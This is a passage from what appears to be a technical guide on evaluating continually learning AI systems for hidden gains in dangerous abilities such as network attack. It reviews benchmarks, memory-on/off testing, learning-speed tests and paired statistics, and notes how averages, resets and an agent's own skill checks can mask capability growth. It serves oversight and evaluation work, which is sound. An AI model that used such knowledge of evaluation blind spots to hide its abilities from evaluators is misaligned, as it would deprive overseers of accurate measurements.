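| The same, with much more data | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4% | 9.7% | 38.7% (free-form maths) |
| The same, with much more data on code | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7% | 6.7% | 15.8% (free-form maths) |

For someone monitoring frequent small updates, s1.1 is the most worrying example because it shows that a small update can produce a large gain. Its training used little data and caused little forgetting, and its overall backward transfer was only 6.2%, yet it newly solved almost a third of the free-form maths problems.

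OpenThinker3 made a large gain that its total score barely shows. After correction for guessing, the share of items it answered correctly rose from 28.9% to 66.0% in free-form maths, but only from 62.1% to 62.8% overall. In the culture category, which consists of two tests about sports and films, the share fell from 45.3% to 23.3%. An equal-weight average of the ten categories would have risen by about 4.5 points, so free-form maths probably has little or no weight in the published total. The weighting may therefore have hidden the gain as much as forgetting did.

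Narrow training seems most likely to cause masking. Models trained on one or two subjects generally forgot more in other categories than models trained on mixed data. Whether the training used worked examples or reinforcement learning made little difference. A continually learning agent that spends months on one kind of work resembles the narrowly trained models. But developers planned these training stages and chose their data, so the effects may differ in size for a system that learns from its users.

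### CapTrack and a design that looks for gains

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) is one of the broadest searches for losses. It used 28 established benchmarks, with about 19,300 test items, to evaluate seven models after further training on legal or medical data. After legal training, a version of Qwen 3 with 80 billion weights looked stable on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge (+0.4%), and IFEval, a test of following instructions (+0.7%), but its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%. These percentages are relative to the starting model's scores, so a fall of 16.4% from a score of 80 would be about 13 points.

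CapTrack divides what it measures into three groups. "Can" covers what a model can do when well prompted, "will" covers its default behavior, such as refusing or writing at length, and "how" covers whether it follows formats, uses tools correctly and keeps to instructions over several turns. Thede and colleagues designed CapTrack to measure stability, not new learning, and they report the models' progress in law and medicine separately. Their labels for losses run from "none" to "catastrophic", and any change better than −1% counts as "none", so a model that doubled its score would get the same label as one that had not changed.

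An evaluator could keep most of this design and use it to look for gains. The "can" group would need tests of dangerous abilities, such as the separate steps of a network attack, including enough items that the reference checkpoint fails. The scale would need levels for gains as well as losses. Reporting both scores would also be better than reporting a relative change, which makes a rise from 2% to 6% (a 200% gain) look larger than a rise from 60% to 75% (a 25% gain).

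The three groups are worth keeping because they separate ability from disposition and format. After preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, Llama models scored 7.1% worse on refusing unsafe requests, a matter of disposition. A model that learns to format its answers correctly can gain points on any test that a program marks. If the "how" scores and the exploit-writing score rise together, the evaluator should check whether the reference checkpoint failed because its answers were badly formatted.

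### Thomson: a higher average with losses inside it

In August 2026, Thomson Reuters reported on Thomson-1.0-Large, which it built by further training the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B, mainly for legal, tax and journalistic work. The original Qwen model is therefore a clear reference checkpoint. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) calls the method continual learning, although the company trained the model in planned stages and did not let it learn from use. The computing for the final training run cost less than $450,000, so many organisations could afford to change an open model this much.

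The overall score, an equal-weight average of 24 benchmarks, rose from 73.0 to 78.5. Averaging the published rows reproduces both figures. The following rows rose and fell the most.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson-1.0-Large | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | +45.8 |
| Long context | 53.0 | 75.3 | +22.3 |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 70.6 | 85.7 | +15.1 |
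| Factuality | 76.2 | 73.7 | −2.5 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | −4.0 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 60.3 | −6.4 |

Political neutrality alone accounts for about a third of the rise in the average, and the three largest gains together account for almost two thirds. Neutrality is more a disposition than an ability, so the average overstates how much more capable the model became. Without the neutrality row, the mean gain would be 3.7 points instead of 5.5.

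Only four of the 24 benchmark scores fell, and one of those, maths, fell by less than a point. Chen, Parker and colleagues say that their approach almost completely eliminates the forgetting common in narrow training. That is generous, because coding and robustness each lost more than 9% of their starting scores, which would count as "moderate" forgetting under CapTrack, developed partly at the same company. Resistance to adversarial testing, which the average leaves out, also fell from 95.9 to 93.4. Such losses don't seem inevitable, because robustness rose from 48.7 to 56.3 when the company trained a smaller model with the same approach, although coding fell in that model too.

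The long-context row may be the most interesting one for someone watching for danger. An agent that gets better at handling long inputs might also get better at keeping track of a long attack, though this test alone can't show that. Long context accounted for 2.5 of the 3.2 points by which the average for general abilities rose, and reporting only the average would hide this.

The table has no benchmark for biological, chemical or cyber capability, so a reader can't infer from the lower coding score that the model became worse at finding security flaws, or from the higher average that it became more dangerous. Either conclusion would need targeted tests on both the Qwen model and Thomson.

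### Lost access and lost ability

When a system fails a task that it used to pass, it may have lost the ability, or it may only have stopped showing it under the test conditions. Harmon and colleagues found several cases of the second kind. When they asked models trained on code a question in ordinary chat format, such as who was president of the United States, some put the answer inside a program. Forgetting looked severe in this format but much smaller when the prompt began with a few worked examples.

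Other models answered with a number when the test required the letter of an option. One maths model had seemed unusually forgetful, but its apparent losses shrank when a second language model was used to extract the answers. Harmon and colleagues therefore warn that their measure of forgetting can reflect a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has. They cite a 2024 paper in which Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan concluded that fine-tuning changes which task a model infers it should do, rather than erasing its abilities.

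Recovery after further training is another sign that a model hasn't fully lost an ability. Thede and colleagues found that instruction tuning on legal data lowered Llama models' scores for following instructions by 13.5%, but that after preference training the scores were only 1.7% below the starting point. The ability had probably survived in some form, though the evidence isn't conclusive, because the preference data included general conversation, reasoning and programming, and may have retaught some of it.

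The same caution applies to dangerous skills. Suppose a system's score for writing exploits falls from 60% to 30% after an update. Before treating this as good news, the evaluator should read some of the failed attempts, add worked examples to the prompt and accept answers in other formats. If the score recovers, the system never lost the skill. If it doesn't, that is still only weak evidence that the skill is gone, because a better prompt or a short round of training might restore it. With a system that keeps learning, the next update might restore it by accident. A developer should therefore not relax safeguards just because a dangerous ability seems to have faded.

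Apparent gains can also come from better access to knowledge the model already had. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the backward transfer after instruction tuning to this. Such a gain is less impressive as learning, but its source matters less for safety, because a skill that users can reach for the first time adds to the danger wherever it came from. The reference checkpoint's score was therefore too low, and the developer should review any earlier safeguard decisions that relied on it.

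### What to put in the report

A report on a learning system should list each domain's scores for the reference checkpoint and the snapshot, with items gained and items lost in separate columns. It should never give a single average as its main result. It should also name the largest gain within each domain, because a domain score is itself an average that can hide a large gain in one subject. The table below shows this for an invented system tested in four domains.

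| Domain | Items | Reference checkpoint | Snapshot | Items gained | Items lost | Largest gain in one subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 400 | 35% | 52% | 92 | 24 | Gaining administrator rights: +38 points |
| Biology | 300 | 70% | 69% | 18 | 21 | Virology: +4 points |
| Programming | 500 | 80% | 75% | 20 | 45 | Network code: +6 points |
| General knowledge | 1,000 | 82% | 77.4% | 50 | 96 | Computing: +5 points |

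The pooled score across all 2,200 items would fall slightly, from 71.4% to 71.1%, while an equal-weight average of the domains would rise by 1.6 points. The separate columns show that the system improved considerably at one stage of a network attack but forgot a little of almost everything else.

Like thresholds, the domains and subjects should be fixed before the test so that nobody can hide a gain by redrawing them into larger groups. The largest gain in a long list is also the one most likely to be a fluke, so the first response should be to repeat the test. Losses show that the system has become less useful or less reliable, but they should never offset a gain in a dangerous ability, because a system that forgets history while learning to take over a hospital's network is more dangerous than before.

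## Testing the system with what it has learned switched on and off

Most benchmarks clear a system's memory before every item. This does no harm if the system doesn't learn, because each item is an independent measurement and the evaluator can average the results into one score. But the reset removes part of what the evaluator wants to measure in a learning system, so a gain like the one Harvey's agents got from their memory would not appear in the score.

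Resetting the system between test items also hides how well it learns. An evaluator can measure what the system has already learned by loading a frozen copy of its learned state before each item of an existing test. Measuring how well it learns is harder, because the evaluator has to determine whether doing the first nine tasks improves performance on the tenth. An obvious shortcut is to run the items of an existing benchmark in sequence without resetting the system.

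Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), the transcript of a talk by Parth Asawa of the University of California, Berkeley, explains why running ordinary benchmark items in sequence doesn't work as a test of learning. Benchmark designers choose items that are independent of one another. Solving the first problem in AIME, an American mathematics competition, barely helps with the second. If a system's score stayed flat over such a sequence, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the system was bad at learning or had nothing to learn. A strong model could also score well on the whole sequence without learning anything.

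### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built a set of tasks to avoid this problem. The benchmark came out in June 2026 and has six sequences with 301 items in total. They cover software repair, radio monitoring, medical cohort studies, database queries, poker and sales forecasting. (Epoch AI also publishes results for an unrelated test with nearly the same name, Epoch AI's *CL-bench*, in which a model has to reason with new knowledge that the prompt supplies.)

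Each sequence had to meet three criteria. First, it had to leave every system room to improve, and what the system could learn had to be specific to the task, so that a stronger model had no advantage from its general training. Second, the items had to share some structure the system could discover, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's habits. Third, the system had to get feedback it could learn from, such as an error message or a failed test. Two or three experts in each field then judged whether the work was realistic and whether experience should help.

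The database sequence shows how this works. An agent answers 40 questions about product reviews in a database with obscure table and column names. One product category stores prices in cents and the others in dollars. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and a correct answer earns

reward = 1 − (queries used / 15)

while a wrong answer earns nothing. An agent that needs three queries to find the right column earns 0.80, and one that remembers it and needs only one query earns 0.93. After question 20 the database changes, so some of the agent's notes become wrong.

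Existing items can still be useful if they share enough structure. The software sequence reuses 19 problems from SWE-bench, but Asawa and colleagues took them from only two projects and from short, continuous periods of development. An agent that has learned a project's layout should need fewer steps to fix the next bug in it.

### Stateful gain

The evaluator runs each sequence with memory and then runs the same items with a reset before each one. Stateful gain is the difference:

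stateful gain = score with learned state − score without it

An item that is hard for the system is hard in both runs, so subtracting removes most of the effect of difficulty. To compare sequences with different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the room the system had to improve:

normalised gain = (score with state − score without state) / (maximum score − score without state)

If a system scores 0.40 without learned state and 0.55 with it, on a test with a maximum of 1, its stateful gain is 0.15. Its normalised gain is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25, meaning it achieved a quarter of the available improvement. In the database sequence, the coding agent Claude Code averaged 0.205 without memory and 0.551 with it, a normalised gain of 0.44.

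Normalised gain is useful for ranking learning methods but can mislead someone watching for danger. A system that rises from 0.90 to 0.925 has the same normalised gain (0.25) as one that rises from 0.40 to 0.55, although the first is far more capable. A safety report should therefore give both raw scores. The score with learned state shows what the system can do, and the gain shows how much of that depends on its experience.

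The radio sequence shows how much a test can miss when it resets a system's memory. An agent reads 90 scans and after each one reports which channels are in use, including those that are temporarily silent. Subtracting the published gains from the published scores shows that all 12 systems scored about 19.8 out of 90 without memory, so an ordinary test would have rated them the same. With memory, they scored anywhere from 19.8 to 46.2.

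### What the benchmark found

The table shows half of the systems that Asawa and colleagues tested. The "plain context" systems put the full record of earlier items in the model's input. The others compress, select or rewrite that record. The reward column compares each system with GPT-5.4 running without memory, and the gain column compares each system with itself.

| Memory | Model | Normalised reward | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
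|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $39 |
| Mem0, which retrieves selected memories | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18 |
| ACE, which keeps a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $63 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $32 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. Plain context did rank first, and it beat ACE, which cost the most and gained little. Its advantage over Mem0 is less clear, because the two gained practically the same amount when both used GPT-5.4. In the talk, Asawa tentatively explains the result by suggesting that a system may become too confident in what it has written down, which makes it harder to revise.

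Memory sometimes made results worse. In the poker sequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (a unit of betting) over 120 hands without memory, but 115 with its notepad. An evaluator who tested only with memory would have underestimated how well the model can play. For a dangerous ability, the higher of the two scores is the safer estimate, because anyone who can clear the memory could get that result.

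Low gain can also mean that the system failed to use what it had stored. In the medical sequence, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, and its notes from earlier studies covered variables that the fifteenth study lacked. It decided that 28 of the groups belonged to another study and gave the same estimate for all of them. The agent had the relevant knowledge stored, and might have used it if reminded to consult its notes. Before concluding that learned state adds nothing, an evaluator should check in the logs whether the system read the relevant notes.

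The public leaderboard has hardly changed since. In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* still listed 12 systems, none using a model newer than Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4, although the same page gave results on other tests for models as recent as GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain context still led on reward, but Claude Code had tied with it on gain, at 24.1%. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 had a higher gain than plain context, at 22.4% against 18.9%. The ranking therefore covers models from early 2026 and provides little evidence of how well the newest ones learn.

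The size of the gains is also less certain than the published intervals suggest. Asawa and colleagues ran most systems five times with memory but only once without it, so the intervals leave out chance variation in the baseline. They did not test any system that updates its weights. The design would allow this, because a reset can restore old weights as easily as it can clear a notepad.

### EvoPathBench and frozen snapshots

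Continual Learning Bench scores a system while it is learning, so each result reflects both what the system already knew and what it was still learning. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with EvoPathBench, a benchmark that appeared in September 2026. It follows agents that trade in a simulated market based on real price records. The model and its tools stay fixed, and only the learned state changes.

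Each agent goes through five learning episodes. Before the first and after each of the five, the evaluator makes a read-only copy of the agent's learned state and tests that copy on episodes the agent never learns from. This prevents the agent from carrying anything it learns during a test into the next learning episode. The evaluator ends up with six snapshots of each agent, tested on matching episodes.

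A rising score across those snapshots doesn't prove that learning caused the rise, so Lin and colleagues compare the learning agent with a baseline that goes through the same episodes and keeps nothing. They also run the same snapshot with its learned state switched off to measure the stateful gain of a frozen system. The two comparisons should give similar results in EvoPathBench because the weights never change. If a system retrained its weights, the comparison with an unchanged baseline would include the effect of the new weights, while the state-off test would leave those weights in place and measure only the contribution of the learned state.

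The benchmark has 1,800 streams (sequences of episodes) in three forms. Each form starts with one kind of market, such as one where prices follow a trend.

| Stream | Learning episodes | What the tests measure |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Five in the same kind of market | Whether the agent can use what it learned in unseen episodes |
| Interference | Two in the first kind of market, then three in other kinds | Whether the skill survives unrelated learning |
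| Reversal | Three under one rule, then two under the opposite rule | Whether the agent replaces a rule that no longer holds |

### Gains that did not transfer

For the accumulation streams, Lin and colleagues tested the final snapshot on two sets of unseen episodes. One set resembled the learning episodes, while the other posed the same underlying problem but changed how the agent saw the market or which opponents it faced. The table shows how much each of the five methods that build up written skills differed from the baseline on the benchmark's trading score.

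| Method | Similar episodes | Changed episodes |
|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | +1.60 | +0.54 |
| Trace2Skill | +0.82 | +0.29 |
| SkillOpt | +0.76 | −0.27 |
| SkillGrad | +0.56 | −0.38 |
| SkillX | +0.25 | −0.09 |

All five methods helped in familiar conditions, but three hurt performance when conditions changed. Even SkillBoost's advantage shrank by two thirds. Lin and colleagues also ran a single SkillBoost snapshot 50 times on one similar episode and 50 times on one changed episode. It beat the baseline in 43 runs of the similar episode but lost to it in 48 runs of the changed one, so bad luck doesn't explain the failure.

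An evaluator needs some test tasks that resemble what the system has experienced and some that don't. An agent that has worked in one company's network for months may have become very good at attacking similar networks but no better at attacking others. Testing it only on an unfamiliar network would miss this gain, while testing it only on a familiar one would make the gain look more general than it is. Even a narrow gain can be dangerous if many possible targets resemble the network where the agent learned.

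The order of experience mattered as much as its content. Lin and colleagues gave SkillOpt the same five episodes in three different orders, and its final advantage over the baseline was +5.6, −3.9 or +0.9, depending on the order. SkillBoost did worst in the order in which SkillOpt did best. This was a small side experiment, but it suggests that a fresh copy given roughly the same work as the deployed system could end up with quite different abilities. Evaluators therefore need to test the deployed system's own learned state.

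### Losses in a minority of paths

In the interference streams, Lin and colleagues measured how far each agent's score fell between the second and fifth episodes. With SkillOpt, scores fell in only 20.8% of cases, but by an average of 5.6 points. The worst tenth of cases accounted for about 87% of the total loss. SkillBoost improved on average over the same period, but its score fell in 21.3% of cases.

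The baseline shows almost the same concentration of losses that Lin and colleagues stress in SkillOpt. Its scores fell in 23.6% of cases, and the worst tenth accounted for about 81% of its total loss, even though it had learned nothing and so had nothing to forget. Much of the concentration must therefore come from the market and from chance. The evidence that SkillOpt itself causes harm is that its losses were larger, averaging 1.45 points over all cases against 0.93 for the baseline.

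When many copies of an agent learn separately, their average score can hide a few copies that have changed a lot. Lin and colleagues don't report whether gains cluster in the same way as losses, but the experiment with task order makes it plausible. An evaluator responsible for a thousand such copies should test a sample and report both the highest score and the average.

Results on the reversal streams were too uncertain to rank the methods. None of the differences between them remained statistically significant after Lin and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

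### Why a system's own checks are weak evidence

Some agents test a new skill before they save it. A developer might rely on those checks to find out what the agent is learning, since they require no extra testing. Lin and colleagues examined how well such checks predict results on unseen episodes. The checks agreed with those results 56.9% of the time when the agent used a loose acceptance rule and 55.8% when it used a strict one, which is not much better than chance.

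The strict rule made the agent more cautious, but no better at telling helpful updates from harmful ones. It halved the share of harmful updates that the agent saved, from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the agent also missed improvements in 16.5% of cases, compared with none under the loose rule.

Missed improvements matter most to an evaluator watching for growth, because an agent may have written a skill that works, tested it badly and thrown it away. The saved skills would then understate what the system can produce, and the system might later write the same skill again and keep it. The evaluator should ask the developer to keep rejected skills too, and should test any that concern a dangerous ability.

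### When weights and learned state both change

Many systems will change in both ways, getting new weights from retraining while also accumulating notes and skills. The evaluator can separate the two effects by testing four combinations: the reference checkpoint's weights and the snapshot's weights, each with and without a copy of the snapshot's learned state. The scores in this invented example are percentages on a test of network attack.

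| | Learned state off | Learned state on |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 20 | 22 |
| New weights | 24 | 40 |

The full system has gained 20 points since release. An evaluator who tested only the new weights would find a gain of 4. One who tested only the new notes and skills, loaded into the old model, would find a gain of 2. Adding these together gives 6, which leaves 14 points that appear only when the two changes meet:

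interaction = 40 − 24 − 22 + 20 = 14

Such an interaction could easily arise. An agent's notes might describe a long attack in detail, but the old model loses track of the steps halfway through. The new model can follow long instructions, so it could carry out the attack with the notes, though it wouldn't have devised the attack without them.

Lin and colleagues provide some evidence that the value of learned state depends on the model using it. They gave three smaller models skills that a large model, Qwen3.8-Max, had written with SkillBoost. The skills raised the score of a model with 27 billion weights by 1.96 points, but those of models with 9 and 4 billion weights by only 0.03 and 0.27. The three were separate models rather than versions of one, so the result doesn't show how much an ordinary update would change the value of learned state.

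Evaluators should first test the configuration people can use, with the current weights, learned state and scaffold. If they can do only one more run, they should test the reference checkpoint. The other two combinations help the developer decide what to do about the gain. In the example, clearing the memory would lower the score to 24 and restoring the old weights would lower it to 22, so either step would remove most of the danger. If the new weights alone had scored 38, clearing the memory would have barely lowered the score.

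The combinations also show when the system needs testing again. Combining a new model with an existing store of skills creates an untested system, even if the new model passed its tests with an empty memory and the skills did no harm with the old model. If the scaffold has changed too, there are eight combinations. Testing the full system, and then testing it with each change removed separately, takes four runs, plus one for the reference checkpoint.

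When a product has many users, each user or company may have a separate memory. A developer can't test all of these memories, and many will contain private material. The most useful memories to sample, with permission, are those built up during work close to a dangerous ability, such as security testing. If the developer can't get permission, it can give a copy of the system similar work and test the resulting memory. This is a poorer substitute because the order of tasks can affect the result, as the experiment with task order shows, so the developer should try several orders.

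### Measuring how fast a system could learn

Testing a snapshot shows what the system can do now, but an evaluator may also need to know what it could learn before the next test. One way to find out is to give a copy of the system a fixed amount of practice in a safe stand-in for the dangerous domain, then test it on tasks it hasn't seen. For network attacks, the stand-in could be a closed network of invented machines with planted flaws. The evaluator gives the reference checkpoint the same practice and compares the results.

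| | Before practice | After 50 practice tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reference checkpoint | 20% | 26% |
| Snapshot | 20% | 44% |

An ordinary test would show no difference between the snapshot and the reference checkpoint, because both score 20% before practice. But with practice the snapshot improves by 24 points and the reference checkpoint by 6, so the system now gains four times as much from practice on this skill. That could happen if earlier work had taught it to keep better notes or to look for the cause of a failure.

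The budget should fix the number of tasks, the computing power and the amount of feedback, since more of any of them could speed up learning. It is sensible to match the budget to the amount of relevant experience the system will get before its next full test. If the system handles about 200 security tasks a week and the evaluator tests it monthly, 800 practice tasks would show roughly how capable it might be by the next test.

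*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) reports an early experiment that shows what such a measurement can reveal. The experiment used SEAL, a method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a model writes its own training examples and training settings, together called a self-edit, and then trains on them. The Mint column on safety testing took its opening example from this experiment.

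The puzzles came from ARC, a collection in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. Zweiger and colleagues used 11 tasks for training and 8 for evaluation, choosing ones that a Llama model with one billion weights could solve with the best possible training settings. During training, the model wrote 15 self-edits for each task. The researchers applied each one separately, which gave 15 updated models per task, and rewarded only the self-edits that led to a correct answer. The model then wrote five self-edits for each evaluation task, for a total of 40 attempts.

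| Condition | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0% |
| Self-edits from a model with no practice in writing them | 20% |
| Self-edits after training with SEAL | 72.5% |

Both models in the lower two rows could retrain themselves, so the rise from 20% to 72.5% reflects a better ability to learn. An ordinary test of the base model, which scored zero, could not have predicted this rise. However, the 40 attempts cover only eight tasks, all of which the researchers knew to be within the model's reach. SEAL also scored lower than the model did with training settings the researchers had found themselves.

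Choosing tasks that the system can learn makes sense in a test of learning speed, for the same reason that Continual Learning Bench requires a shared structure. But the success rate then doesn't measure the chance of learning any given task in the domain. The test should also let the system learn in every way open to it after release, or it will underestimate how fast the system can learn. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, points out that a self-edit could in principle change the scaffold or the way the model works through a problem, although both studies limited self-edits to training data and settings.

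### Applying these designs to dangerous abilities

Neither Continual Learning Bench nor EvoPathBench tests anything dangerous. A sceptic can fairly object that skill at forecasting furniture sales or trading in a simulated market is no evidence of skill at breaking into computers. Lin and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say their framework should carry over to other domains, but they call testing it beyond trading a critical next step. They also note that their experiments don't cover deliberate attacks on an agent's memory, such as planted malicious notes.

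The objection applies much more to the scores than to the comparisons. An evaluator can run any existing targeted test with learned state on and off, and with old and new weights. AISI's simulated attack ranges or a set of virology questions would suit this. The evaluator needs a frozen copy of the system and money for the extra runs.

Measuring how fast a system learns a dangerous skill requires new tasks, but the criteria of Continual Learning Bench don't fully suit this purpose. They require something to learn that is specific to the task sequence, such as the column names in one database, so that general ability doesn't affect the result. Someone worried about cyberattacks cares more about whether practice makes an agent better at attacking networks in general than about whether it can memorise one network. A safety version therefore also needs the transfer tests from EvoPathBench. The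 agent would practise on one group of invented networks, and the evaluator would test it on new networks of the same design and then on networks of a different design. The evaluator could also use interference streams, in which the agent does ordinary office work between two tests of its attack skills.

Learning in the stand-in also has to predict learning in the real domain, and nobody has shown this for any dangerous ability. Evaluators could test it by checking whether the systems that learn fastest in the stand-in also learn fastest on realistic attack ranges. This is harder in biology, where a laboratory experiment can take days to show whether it has worked. A simulation that corrects the agent within seconds may make it look like a much faster learner than it would be in practice. Any practical exercise would also have to use harmless organisms.

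The test sequences are also short. Those in Continual Learning Bench have between 12 and 120 items and those in EvoPathBench have only five learning episodes, while a deployed agent may handle thousands of tasks. A system that learns slowly but never stops would look safe in both. Neither study tested a system that retrains its weights, so evaluators have no results yet for systems that combine both kinds of learning.

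Testing how fast a system learns in a dangerous domain makes it more dangerous, at least for a while. The evaluator should run the practice on a separate copy with no connection to the outside world or to the deployed system's memory, and delete the copy's weights and notes afterwards. The evaluator should protect the logs in the same way, because another system could learn the same skill from a record of what the agent tried and what worked.

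## Telling a real gain from noise, test conditions and test exposure

An evaluator can test the right copies of a system on the right tasks and still misread the result. Language models answer differently from one run to the next, a change in the test software can affect a score, and a system that learns from use may have already processed the test questions. Any of these can produce an apparent gain in a system that has learned nothing useful.

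### The same items for both copies

Suppose the reference checkpoint solves 70% of 500 items and the snapshot solves 73%. If the evaluator treats these as two unrelated samples, the standard error of the difference is

√( [0.70 × 0.30 + 0.73 × 0.27] / 500 ) = 0.0285

Dividing the difference by its standard error gives z = 0.03 / 0.0285 = 1.05. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96 in either direction, which would happen by chance alone in only 5% of comparisons. On this calculation, the three-point rise is not statistically significant evidence of a gain.

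The calculation ignores the fact that both copies answered the same items. Suppose 30 items turned from wrong to right, 15 turned from right to wrong, and the other 455 did not change. McNemar's test uses only the 45 items that changed. If the system's ability had stayed the same, each of them would have been as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like a coin toss. The result is

z = (30 − 15) / √(30 + 15) = 2.24

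An exact version of the test, which is better suited to small counts, gives a probability of about 4% for a split this uneven. The same rise is now reasonable evidence of a gain, even though the evaluator has run no extra items.

Pairing helps less when more items change. If 85 items had changed from wrong to right and 70 from right to wrong, the score would also have risen by three points, but z would be only 1.2. Two copies of one system usually agree on most items, so pairing is especially useful for comparing them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommended comparing models question by question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, using the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference between them. Pairing raised z to 1.7, and averaging each task's results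 over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

### How many items a gain needs

To plan a test, give each item a value of +1 if the snapshot newly solves it, −1 if it newly fails it, and 0 otherwise. The average value is the gain, *g*. If a share *d* of the items changes in either direction, the variance of one item's value is d − g², so the standard error over *N* items is √((d − g²) / N). For an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% level, the gain has to equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for *N* gives

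N ≈ 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

In the example, *d* is 9% and *g* is 3%, so the evaluator needs about 777 items. With 500 items, the chance of detecting a true gain of that size is about 61%. The table shows how the number of items needed grows as the gain shrinks.

| Gain | Paired, 10% of items change | Paired, 20% of items change | Unpaired, starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,800 | 15,700 | 32,600 |
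| 2 points | 2,000 | 3,900 | 8,100 |
| 3 points | 860 | 1,700 | 3,500 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 1,200 |
| 10 points | 70 | 150 | 290 |

In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) derives an equivalent formula and applies it to 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. Paired tests needed fewer items in every case, by a median factor of 2.15. Kotawala also warns about the common shortcut of taking the sample size for unpaired groups, which several standard calculators give, and then adjusting it for pairing. This can leave users with half the items they need. In one worked example, the shortcut gives 515 items when the correct figure is 1,028.

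Real test sets fit the same pattern. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-classification benchmark, could detect paired differences of about 0.35 points with 38,377 documents, but only 1.2 to 2.4 points with 1,001. Tests of dangerous abilities are usually much smaller. If the results change on 20% of the tasks in a 40-task test, the smallest gain an evaluator can reliably detect is about 18 points.

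The formula also assumes that items are independent, but many are not. Several tasks may come from one software project or concern the same virus, so a system that learns one thing may pass them all. When Kotawala accounted for questions being grouped by subject in the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the number of unresolved gaps among the nine between neighbouring models in the top ten rose from four to six.

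### What repeated runs can and cannot fix

Wang distinguishes prediction noise, which arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, from data noise, which arises because the benchmark contains one particular sample of questions. Averaging several runs of each question reduces prediction noise, but data noise shrinks only if the evaluator adds questions or compares models question by question on the same set.

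On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, an unpaired comparison at 50% accuracy with one run per question needs a difference of about 11 percentage points to reach significance. Pairing results by question or averaging several runs per question lowers that to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging across neighbouring checkpoints, as Wang did on SWE-bench Verified, would be risky for a learning system because it blends versions that may differ in ability. Averaging repeated runs of one frozen snapshot avoids that problem.

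A total score can stay stable even when the individual predictions are quite noisy. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a retest of Claude Opus 5 on 18 flawed mechanics problems. The model rejected nine in the first run and eight in the second, but gave the same verdict both times on only 11. Someone comparing the runs item by item could easily have mistaken the seven changed verdicts for learning and forgetting.

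*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) starts with a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same unchanged model. The difference should be zero, so the spread of measured differences shows how large a false change can be. The study concerns dispositions such as accepting human oversight, but the method also applies to ability. Most of the noise came from the tested model rather than from the AI judge, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

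Kaplan also recommends that evaluators who report "no change" state how large a change the test could have missed. If a snapshot newly passes 20 of 500 items and newly fails 20 others, the measured gain is zero, but the 95% interval runs from about −2.5 to +2.5 points. An evaluator should report that interval, because a reader may otherwise find a weak test's result reassuring.

Noise misleads most when someone picks out the best score. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a team that ranked checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run on 36 questions, where the 95% interval is about 16 points either way. When the team used 500 samples, the peak scores fell by 7 to 11 points. The leading checkpoint stayed in first place, but most of its lead had been luck. An evaluator who picks a checkpoint for its high score should test it again before reporting the size of the gain.

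### Benchmarks with a steady signal

Some benchmarks fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next while the model hardly changes. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, define two quantities for comparing them:

signal = (highest model score − lowest model score) / mean score

noise = standard deviation over one model's last checkpoints / mean score

Researchers used small models to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better large model. Their predictions were more often correct on benchmarks with a higher ratio of signal to noise (a correlation of 0.79), but neither signal nor noise alone was a good guide to how often they were correct. On ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, noise spread the scores from the last 30 checkpoints of models with one billion weights over a range of 1.7 points.

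Developers now use this kind of analysis to choose benchmarks. *Olmo 3* (2025) measured noise over the final 50 checkpoints of an earlier model. It replaced subsets of 1,000 items with full test sets and dropped yes-or-no tests such as BoolQ, on which models tended to swing between always giving the more common answer and always giving the rarer one. It kept CruxEval, a test of predicting what code will do, because it measured a distinct ability, but left it out of the average because it was too noisy. An evaluator should likewise keep a noisy test of a dangerous ability, leave it out of the average, and run it more times.

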